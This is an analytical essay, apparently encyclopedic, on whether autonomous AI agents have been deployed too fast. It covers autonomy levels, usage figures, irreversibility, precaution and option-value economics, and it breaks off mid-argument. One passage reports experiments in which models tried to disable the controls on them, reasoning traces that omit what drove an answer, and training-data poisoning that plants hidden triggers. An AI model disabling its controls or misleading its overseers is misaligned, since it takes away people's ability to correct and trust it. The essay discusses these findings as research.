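# Has society moved too fast in deploying increasingly autonomous AI systems?

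## What autonomous AI is and what "too fast" could mean

Autonomous AI systems are machines and programs that carry out tasks while people direct few or none of the individual steps. Some drive taxis with nobody at the wheel, and others write and repair software, search the web and send messages. Researchers, executives and governments disagree about whether companies put such systems to use before anyone understood them well enough. They disagree partly about facts, and partly about words because they often have in mind different systems, different stages of work on them, and different standards for what would count as too fast.

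### Agents and their autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions. It is usually built around a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Engineers add software that lets the model open files, browse the web, run code and keep notes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users often state the goal in ordinary language, and the model then plans, reasons and uses its tools in repeated rounds. The same model can answer questions in one product and power an agent in another.

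No definition of "agent" is generally accepted. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. The choice of definition affects any count of agents in use. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage data, treats the company's Codex product as an agent and ChatGPT as a chatbot. Yet in one week of June 2026, 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT involved an outside tool, while nearly 40% of exchanges with Codex used no outside tool.

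Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers choose how autonomous a system is, and that this is separate from how capable it is. A simple program that runs calculations all day with nobody watching has far more autonomy than a very capable agent that must ask before every action.

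Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has its own levels for driving. Feng and colleagues grade agents on five levels by the role left to the user, using a request for economic research as their example. For another example, suppose an online shop's checkout sometimes charges customers twice, and a programmer has an agent that can read the code, change it, test it and publish the result. The agent has the same abilities at every level.

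At level 1 the programmer is an operator and runs the repair herself. She reads the complaints and decides which part of the code to inspect. The agent explains a passage when she asks and may suggest a corrected line, but the code doesn't change until she accepts it. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work, with the agent trying to reproduce the double charge while she goes through the payment records. She can rewrite the agent's work or take over at any moment.

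At level 3, the programmer becomes a consultant. The agent now plans and carries out most of the repair and asks her about what she knows best, such as whether the shop would rather delay a payment than risk a duplicate. She can comment and request changes but may not be able to take over. At level 4, she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck or has reached a consequential step. It finds the fault, writes and tests the correction, then asks for a password or for permission to put the new code on the live site. At level 5, she is an observer. The agent finds and repairs the fault, publishes the repair, and tries another if one attempt fails. She can read a log of its actions, but her only control is a switch that shuts it off.

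Each level needs its own means of control. Feng and colleagues list these and place systems that existed in June 2025:

| Level and user's role | Control that the design must include | Example, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans; the agent acts only on request or with approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | User and agent can hand work over to each other and both see its progress | OpenAI's computer-using agent, Operator |
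| 3, consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Google's Gemini Deep Research |
| 4, approver | Requests for approval before consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | Cognition's coding agent, Devin |
| 5, observer | Emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, an automated researcher |

A level describes how a system is designed, but people may use the system carelessly. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers can lose interest and click "yes" to everything. They also note that an agent requiring one easy approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one requiring none.

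Users also move along the scale on their own. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires approval for each action unless the user changes the setting. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. That is plausible, although the interruption rate doesn't measure whether users caught the mistakes that mattered.

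### Development and deployment

Development is the training and improvement of AI models, including the work a company does before anyone else uses them. Deployment is putting a system to real use, where its actions affect people. Between the two, developers connect the trained model to tools and add safeguards.

Deployment gives an AI system the authority to act. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as the stage that connects what a model has learned to real accounts, tools and permissions, and gives a practical reason for distinguishing the stages. If the shop's agent deletes customer records during its repair, the cause may be a bad habit from training or the shop's decision to give a repair tool the power to delete. More training might correct the habit, while the shop could revoke the tool's delete permission that same afternoon.

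Two cases are hard to classify as either development or deployment. AI companies use their own unreleased agents to build the next models. This is part of development, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it internal deployment and notes that outsiders can see little of it. Companies also publish open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The people who download the model, rather than the developer, then decide whether and how to deploy it.

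People often cite opinions about AI development as evidence about deployment, and vice versa. But someone who wants to halt the training of more powerful models may be content with today's driverless taxis, and a doctor who wants to keep agents away from prescriptions may want laboratory research to continue at full speed. The calls in 2026 for pacing, which means slowing AI progress so that safety work and oversight can keep up, concern development more than the agents already on sale, so they are not enough on their own to show that deployment has been too fast.

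### Pandora's jar and three tests

In *Works and Days*, a Greek poem of about 700 BC, Hesiod tells how Zeus punished humankind for the theft of fire. Zeus had the gods make a woman, Pandora, and sent her to earth with a jar, which a later mistranslation turned into a box. When she opened the jar, toil and sickness flew out over the world. Only Hope was still inside when she put the lid back.

The modern Pandora's Box argument is that companies are releasing autonomous AI before anyone understands it, and that nobody will be able to undo the release.

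Readers have long disagreed about whether the hope left in Pandora's jar is a comfort. *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI*, a World Economic Forum essay, argues that for the Greeks Hope usually stood for a lack of foresight, and likens it to the confidence that people will fix AI's problems as they come up. It also quotes technology leaders who warned about weapons in 2017, "Once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close." People have since applied the phrase to AI of every kind.

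Deployment could be too fast relative to our ability to undo it, the reliability of the systems, or the ability of institutions to oversee them.

Undoing means different things for an action, a product and a way of working. A programmer can restore yesterday's code in minutes but cannot unsend an email to ten thousand customers. A company can switch off a service that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall open weights once others have copied them. A firm that has dismissed the staff who used to do a job may be unable to manage without the agent that replaced them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million, or about 8,000, were irreversible. The estimate covers individual actions, so it is little help in judging whether an industry could go back to working without agents.

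Reliability depends on the length of a task as well as its difficulty. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a ten-step task without a mistake about 90% of the time, and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. How much reliability is enough depends on how much harm a mistake can do, so an agent that drives a car needs to be more reliable than one that books restaurants.

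Regulators, courts, hospitals and the companies themselves are responsible for overseeing AI systems. They need to see what the systems do, set conditions for their use and enforce those conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing agents, with strictness depending on the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of the field and the range of things the agent can do. But it says that testing and deployment have fewer established technical practices than other stages in an agent's life.

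A system can pass one test and fail another. A city could suspend an unreliable driverless taxi fleet within a day, while an agent with open weights might work very well and still be impossible to recall.

### Too fast compared with what?

Whether deployment seems too fast can depend on what it is compared with. Anthropic compared use with capability. The evaluation group METR had estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the median stretch of work without a stop lasted about 45 seconds, and only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic calls this an "overhang", meaning that people allow agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. By that measure deployment was slow, but Anthropic notes that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the five hours are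 human working time and the 42 minutes are the machine's. Success on half of the tasks in a test with nothing at stake also does not show that an agent should be given more freedom.

The more useful comparison is with a slower release that was actually available. A company could have sold the same agent at the approver level and held back the observer level, or opened a taxi service in two cities and waited a year before adding more. Critics then have to say what the slower release would have prevented or what people would have learned from it, and count what people would have lost by waiting. Pointing to the benefits of the faster release isn't enough to defend it, because the slower one might have brought most of them too.

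The answer also depends on whether one judges a release by what people knew at the time or by how it turned out. A release can be reckless at the time and still turn out well, or careful and still turn out badly.

### What agents do in December 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the most experience operating autonomous vehicles on US roads. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported on September 2 that its service had reached 14 cities. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, a company spokesperson said on November 17 that Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week. FutureSearch also puts Waymo's weekly driverless distance at roughly 3.9 million miles in the second quarter and 6 million by November 24.

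Use of software agents has grown faster, but is less widespread, than the attention to them might suggest. Johnston and colleagues found that weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, yet fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used it in the preceding four weeks. The share was 17.3% among users with business accounts. In July, NDTV reported that Codex and the newer ChatGPT Work had 10 million users combined, compared with more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT.

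People who do use agents give them substantial work. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026, 70.2% of individual Codex users had made at least one request for something that would take a person over an hour. The share requesting tasks that would take more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Programming is still the main use, accounting for almost half of the tool use that Anthropic sampled in late 2025 and early 2026. By Anthropic's count, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of a coding agent has since more than doubled from its late-2025 level. Use is now growing faster in other fields. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that since February it has grown 108-fold among legal staff and 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, compared with fivefold in engineering, where use began earlier.

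People still seem to be involved in most of this work. In Anthropic's sample, 73% of actions appeared to have a human somewhere in the process. Anthropic's own model classified the actions from fragments of each task, without access to reviews that customers carried out elsewhere.

Figures like these measure how far deployment has gone. Judging whether it has gone too fast requires other kinds of evidence, none of which covers all three tests. Theory can show what has to be true for the Pandora's Box argument to hold, and economic models can show when waiting is better, given assumptions about harm and learning. The history of drugs, chemicals and machines includes cases of early release and of harmful delay, though each differs from AI in important ways. Controlled tests measure reliability under repeatable conditions. Records from roads, hospitals and offices show what happened outside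 the laboratory, but often lack a fair comparison. Surveys and public statements show what experts and company leaders believe about the pace, though some of them have money or reputation at stake.

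## The argument that releasing autonomous AI cannot be undone

People usually make the Pandora's Box argument in a sentence or two, which hides how much it assumes. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can recall autonomous AI after its release.
2. Nobody can fully know its harms beforehand.
3. Some of those harms would be permanent.
4. Therefore, its release should wait.

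The conclusion doesn't follow yet. Waiting helps only if it allows something useful to happen, such as tests that expose faults or laws that settle who pays for them, and only if that is worth more than what people lose by going without the system. The claim that nobody can know the harms beforehand also weakens the case for waiting, because if an agent's faults appear only among real customers, keeping it in the laboratory for five more years will reveal little about them. So the argument needs a further premise, that tests and small trials would uncover many of the harms, though not all. That is plausible for AI agents, but supporting it requires evidence about testing, which the image of the box doesn't provide.

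### Irreversible or premature?

"Nobody can undo this release" and "this release came too early" are separate complaints, and either can be true alone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, describe a premature release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The company Epic supplied hospitals with software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment. Hospitals should not have been given the software so early, but they could turn it off.

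Encryption software could not be recalled once it had spread, but few people would now want to recall it. The US government restricted its export, proposed a built-in means of reading private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the code of one encryption method on T-shirts. Narayanan and Kapoor recount in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking.

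Irreversibility makes a mistake more expensive. Someone still has to show that the release is a mistake.

### What could people take back?

Published knowledge is the clearest case of something that nobody can take back. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He describes how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade other physicists not to publish on it. Such secrecy tends to undermine itself, because the only convincing way to argue for silence is to reveal the idea. The Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949 and, in Bostrom's view, would have had one within another year or two even without its spies. Yet governments kept some control over bomb material after they lost control of the knowledge. Only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, partly because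 of treaties and partly because plutonium and enriched uranium are so hard to produce.

AI has no exact counterpart to uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many organizations have published their complete code, data and training methods. Governments can still restrict the computing power needed to use this knowledge, by limiting chip exports or licensing large data centers. These limits need continual enforcement, which takes more effort as training gets cheaper and more people can do it with less equipment.

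Open weights also can't be recalled once published, but the developer still decides whether to publish the next model. A company that keeps its weights private and runs the model as a service can correct a fault, close a customer's account or withdraw the model. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for machines that make DNA, in which only a few closely monitored providers would own the machines and sell the DNA. Holding weights back has drawbacks, since outside researchers can't examine the model as freely and people who defend computer systems may lose a useful tool. Any benefit may also be short-lived, because publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay.

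A published model can also become less dangerous over time. If it can find weaknesses in today's software, defenders can use it too, to find and repair them. This won't work for every danger, and it depends on somebody making the repairs.

Economic dependence can be reversed, but slowly. Suppose the owner of the online shop whose agent repairs its checkout dismisses her only programmer. If she later wants to stop using the agent, she has to hire someone to make sense of a year of code that no person wrote. That might take some months and cost her a salary. If her bank, suppliers and competitors have all done the same, there may be too few programmers to hire. Politics also makes reversal harder. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and then obstruct attempts to control it.

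Narayanan and Kapoor expect dependence on AI to build up over decades, as it did with electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned whole buildings and ways of working around them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures predate most of today's agents, whose use has grown quickly from a small base, so they are better evidence of how organizations change than of how much AI is used now.

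Competition makes a release harder to reverse, even when a company could withdraw its agent within hours, because its customers may switch to a rival the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. When a vehicle crashes, people can usually tell whose product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media are much harder to trace, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on automated recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Where rivals won't stop by themselves, a regulator can stop them all at once, but people then lose the product's benefits.

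There is no such regulator between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries have little reason to race each other into careless use, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allowed them. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power. This argument leaves out military uses and cyberattacks, which are the concern of people who think in terms of rival powers. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the United States and its allies must not slow their defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones. An agreement to stop together could meet that concern, but only if each side could check on the other. Such checks for nuclear weapons have taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

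Finally, switching off an agent does not undo the damage it has already done. A bank can refund stolen money and a court can award compensation, but nobody can make strangers forget a medical record or bring back someone who has died. Other technologies also cause permanent harm. Cars kill people, yet few people conclude that they should have been introduced later. The Pandora's Box argument singles out autonomous AI only if the permanent harms are so large, or spread so far before anyone notices, that later improvements could not make up for them.

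### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, explained in 1980 why people often come to depend on a technology before they understand it. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. The critic Evgeny Morozov quotes him in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

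*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, engineers could easily have changed how cars worked, and lawmakers could easily have changed how people used them, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in gasoline. Later everyone could see the problems, but by then so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

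Holding a technology back does not by itself make its harms easier to foresee. If the harms of the car were unforeseeable in 1908, they would have been just as unforeseeable in 1918 had nobody driven one in between. Collingridge concluded that, since people can't predict the consequences, they should make decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct when people would find a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake would do little damage before they fixed it. He also advised keeping several technical options open, managing how a technology becomes entrenched, and reducing the dogmatism of experts. Many small units make it easier to change course than a few very large ones do. Scholars who cite Collingridge often take up his point about correction, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), argue that they undervalue the rest of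 his advice.

For the online shop, this might mean starting the agent at the level where it asks for approval, keeping a programmer who understands the code, and making sure another company's agent could take over. The shop could do all of this while using the agent, so Collingridge's dilemma is a better argument about how to release agents than about when to release them.

Croy's objection to the remedy is that keeping mistakes correctable costs money, because someone has to watch for errors and maintain the alternatives. If nobody can predict a new technology's effects, nobody can say how much this protection is worth spending on either, and the mistakes may turn out to be trivial. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a treatment for AIDS, it can be reasonable to accept less flexibility and move faster.

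Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. The car was a new technology in 1908, but by 1990 people could predict a good deal about what electric cars would do. He recommends that developers always include some correctable options among those they pursue, and that they rely more on prediction as knowledge grows. Some AI agents are also more predictable than others. An agent that books travel is like the electric car, since people know roughly what a wrong booking costs. An agent that helps design its own successor is closer to the car of 1908 because its effects are harder to predict.

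### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Collingridge's approach assumes that people will be able to correct their mistakes. Bostrom asks what would happen if some invention left them no chance to do so.

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, which he credits to luck, not careful policy. He imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could have closed every physics department, but the secret would have leaked or someone would have rediscovered it. They could have confiscated glass and batteries, but not before a few people had destroyed many cities.

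Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and the world has no dependable way to solve problems that require all countries to cooperate. Many people have ordinary motives, but a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts for over a decade.

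Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nobody knows how many technologies remain to be discovered, so the hypothesis can't be used to estimate the probability that AI, or any other technology, will be catastrophic.

It also fits some AI systems much better than others. A black ball is dangerous because it puts great destructive power in many hands, which has little to do with how autonomous a machine is. A company could run fully autonomous taxis without giving anyone the means to destroy a city. A freely copied model that let one person do the work of a team of weapons scientists might come close to Bostrom's easy bomb, even if it did nothing without instructions.

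He argues that a general ability to handle such inventions would take far stronger policing and global government, and for some dangers constant surveillance of everyone. Many people would regard that as a disaster in itself. Delay is not his main remedy, but he allows that a vulnerability can close if someone invents an affordable protection. Delay would then be valuable if people used the time to build the protection and no one else produced the dangerous invention first.

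### The case against full autonomy

An autonomous system might also become harder to recall by escaping the controls that let people stop it. Two papers argue that developers should never fully give up that control.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, sort agents by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between set paths, then selects tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The researchers collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They used these to list 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency, and reasoned through how each is affected as the user gives up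 control. They concluded that risk rises with autonomy for nine of the values, including safety and security, and found both benefits and risks for the other five, including efficiency and helpfulness to the user.

The best argument in "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concerns agents that write their own code, the highest level of autonomy. As long as developers decide which code an agent can use, they can prevent it from taking certain actions, such as contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a route that nobody thought to block. The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is an excellent reason to require a person's approval before a missile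 launch, but a much weaker reason to forbid agents from writing code for low-risk tasks such as sorting invoices.

Mitchell and colleagues show that risk tends to rise with autonomy, but that is not enough to justify a ban. They did not measure how often agents cause harm at each level of autonomy, or how bad the harm is. The pattern may also not hold everywhere, since a machine that takes over from a tired driver could reduce risk. Where risk does rise with autonomy, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Crash risk rises with speed, for example, and governments set speed limits rather than ban driving.

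Mitchell and colleagues also define a fully autonomous agent inconsistently. In their introduction, it can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but in their table of levels, it only has to create and run new code. The table's definition would cover the coding agents that programmers use every day, including one that works in a sealed test environment and asks before each command. The introduction's definition covers only agents without fixed boundaries, which a rule requiring boundaries for every agent would already forbid. At the end, they ask for clear levels of autonomy, reliable ways for people to override an agent, and methods to verify that it stays within its bounds. Their evidence supports limits like these much better than it supports a general ban.

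*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, uses the same phrase differently. It defines a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. An agent that writes code all night toward a goal its user has set would not meet this definition.

The most persuasive of their 12 arguments concern whether people would notice trouble in time. Their evidence includes experiments in which leading models, strongly urged to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls on them. Other researchers found that the reasoning a model writes out can omit part of what led to its answer. Attackers can also corrupt training data, sometimes with fewer than 50 doctored examples, so that a neural network misbehaves only in situations they choose. People have little reason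 to stop monitoring a system that can mislead them even while they monitor it.

Some of their other evidence is much weaker. They cite a count of AI incidents in the news that stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose above 600 after ChatGPT appeared. But the number of users and press interest grew too, so the count can't show that each use became riskier. Their appendix lists 15 examples, mostly news stories and video clips, ranging from a lawyer's trouble with ChatGPT to a hacked robot vacuum cleaner. Few of them involve a system that chose its own objectives.

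Adewumi and colleagues also answer six objections. One is that human supervisors are a bottleneck and society would advance faster without them. They reply that people would lose their autonomy and the sense of making a useful contribution, but they don't weigh this loss against the diseases that faster research might cure. Another is that safety measures already work. Adewumi and colleagues mention a training method whose developers reported a 95% reduction in harmful outputs, and reply that no such measure guarantees safety. Human oversight doesn't guarantee safety either, especially when the overseer approves everything without reading it.

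A more philosophical objection starts from Kant, who held that acting autonomously means acting on moral principle rather than desire. On that view, an autonomous machine would have to be ethical. Adewumi and colleagues answer that humans are the model for machine autonomy, and that humans have kept waging war and discriminating for generations. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that autonomy will make machines good. It doesn't settle whether a machine could have Kant's kind of autonomy, though no product now on the market does.

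They reject any time limit on their position because some of their arguments will always hold, but several of the best ones could stop applying. Better ways to inspect a model's reasoning or detect corrupted data would weaken the case for keeping a person in charge of every kind of task, and a rule based on today's weaknesses ought to come up for review.

### Precaution and its rival

The demand to wait resembles the precautionary principle, which has a mild version and a strict one. Under the mild version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The strict version, in the Wingspread Declaration from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

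The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the demanding version of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Blocking a new drug spares patients its side effects but leaves them with their disease. If any action that might cause harm needs proof of safety, the principle forbids both approving the drug and blocking it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks more than others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, worry about whatever comes easily to mind, and tend to think of nature as benign. Reporters can interview the owner of a company whose records an agent deleted, but if a treatment arrives a year late because researchers couldn't use an agent, nobody knows which patients it would have saved.

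Supporters of waiting can reply that delay only postpones most of an agent's benefits, whereas a permanent harm cannot be undone. Sunstein later allowed for this difference in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, where he proposed that regulators who know little about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. This is the idea behind option value in economics. But he also warned that there can be irreversible harms on all sides. For example, patients whom a medical agent could have saved may die while it awaits approval.

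In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle, which gives great weight to the freedom to innovate and shifts the burden of proof to people who want to restrict a technology. They must count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms and keep any restriction in proportion to the probable damage. This corrects the bias that Sunstein describes, and it suits products that people can improve through experience. It is least convincing for the dangers Bostrom has in mind, because a society would not survive to learn from them.

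A burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. When little is known about agents, the Wingspread rule would keep them off the market and More's would allow them, but neither rule would supply the missing evidence.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put most of their effort into resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, meaning that it may change the world, but gradually and with people in control. They see little promise in identifying the risks before deployment, and even less in confining powerful AI to a few companies. Confining it would take unprecedented cooperation between countries and would make everyone depend on the same few models. Similar dependence on Windows was part of the reason computer worms could do so much damage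 in the 2000s.

A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, but spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud no matter who or what wrote the message. Similarly, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can turn away a would-be terrorist whether he got his instructions from a model or from a library. These defenses are the best answer to the Pandora's Box argument because they keep working after a release that nobody can recall, and they make its consequences less permanent.

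Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the ordinary process of adoption to keep unsafe systems out of important roles. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, for example, would soon be withdrawn for repair, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important. Careful organizations behave this way, but individuals can be less careful. Experienced users of Claude Code often let it run without approving each action. A system might also behave well in small tasks and badly in large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on, with AI's help, before and after deployment.

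The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by a group of forecasters, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and predicts a profound jump in capabilities. If the forecasters are right, defenses that take decades to build will come too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor include open models in their plan because these spread power and help defenders, but they concede that releasing them could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. In their later essay, they accept that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little about it. A government that gave up restrictions now would be relying on defenses it hasn't built.

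Restriction and resilience can also reinforce each other. The later essay strongly opposes emergency powers and licenses for AI models, but is much less critical of government tests before release, since these could give defenders time to prepare. A few months is long enough to fix a known flaw in widely used software but not to secure every hospital, so the value of a short delay depends on what people would do with it.

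### One box, opposite conclusions

The image of the open box appeals both to people who want to stop AI and to people who think it is too late. In *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous* (Scientific American, 2023), the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt treated the box as partly open. He wrote that models based on GPT-4 were already circulating widely, but he wanted a moratorium on anything more powerful. He thought governments could enforce it by shutting down the massive server farms needed to train such models.

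Wang (2023), in *Slowing down Pandora's box*, doubted that anyone could close the box entirely but thought people could make it manageable. He suggested laws that would trigger a moratorium under certain conditions, and a limit, which governments could adjust over time, on the computing power of each training run.

Others argue that restraint is futile because autonomous AI has already been released. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the strongest reasons for that view. The methods are public, rival states can catch up within months, and monitoring data centers becomes less practical as training costs fall. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat attempts at restraint.

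Much of this disagreement disappears when people specify which systems they mean. Nobody can recall model weights that are already on thousands of computers, but a government that can cut off the electricity can stop a new model from being trained. People still disagree about how long that power would last. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today and the cost halves every year. After five years it would cost about $31 million, which many more organizations in many more countries could afford. A limit on large data centers would then have delayed such training by some years, and by fewer if costs fell faster.

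Closing a training center would leave every existing agent in use, though companies could still switch off the ones they run on their own computers.

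## Economic models of how fast to adopt a risky technology

Economic models compare what people lose by waiting with the value of what they learn in the meantime. They show which numbers matter and whether raising each one favors faster or slower adoption. The models can't settle whether AI companies have moved too fast, because the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows.

### What it is worth to wait

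Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed the decision whether to develop a wilderness. Development can be put off until next year, but it can't be undone. So when people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. This is called option value, or "quasi-option value" in Arrow and Fisher's version. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible decision and a chance to learn.

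Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain outcome with its average make irreversible decisions too often.

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that is safe with probability 0.9. A safe agent is worth 20 to society, plus 4 if the company releases it a year earlier. A dangerous one causes a permanent loss of 100. The company can release the agent now, or test it for a year and release it only if the tests find nothing wrong.

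| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 24 − 0.1 × 100 | 11.6 |
| Wait a year that is certain to reveal any danger | 0.9 × 20 | 18 |
| Wait a year that reveals nothing, then release | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 | 8 |

Releasing now has an expected value of 11.6, so someone who compares it only with never releasing will go ahead. This is the mistake Henry described, because waiting a year for perfect testing would raise the value to 18. Real tests are somewhere between perfect and useless. If they catch a real danger with probability q, waiting is worth 8 + 10q, which is more than 11.6 when q exceeds 0.36. The year's delay reduces expected benefits by 3.6 (0.9 × 4), but testing could prevent an expected loss of up to 10.

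So waiting can be worthwhile even with mediocre tests, provided they raise few false alarms. If the tests also flag one safe agent in ten as unsafe, and the company abandons those agents, waiting is better only when q exceeds 0.54.

A larger possible loss can justify more than a short wait. If the loss were 1,000, releasing now would be worth −78.4, and releasing after a year of clean tests would also be worth less than zero unless the tests caught more than 82% of real dangers. With weaker tests, the company should hold the agent back until better ones exist, however long that takes.

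This assumes that the company can learn about the agent without releasing it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption, which he calls "independent learning" because the information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. The assumption is reasonable for a forest, which scientists can study while it stands, but less clearly so for an agent that nobody has used.

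### Why a more powerful technology might call for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the argument for waiting to a technology that could spread through a whole economy. Each sector, such as banking or education, can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If so, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. The paper's example is secondary schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

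They imagine a planner who wants the best for society as a whole and who doesn't know whether the disaster will come. Each year without one makes the planner a little more confident that it never will. In each sector, the planner compares the extra output from switching now with the expected loss, which is the product of three things:

- the chance that the disaster strikes in the near future;
- the chance that the sector would then be stuck with the new technology;
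- the present value of everything the sector would lose by being stuck.

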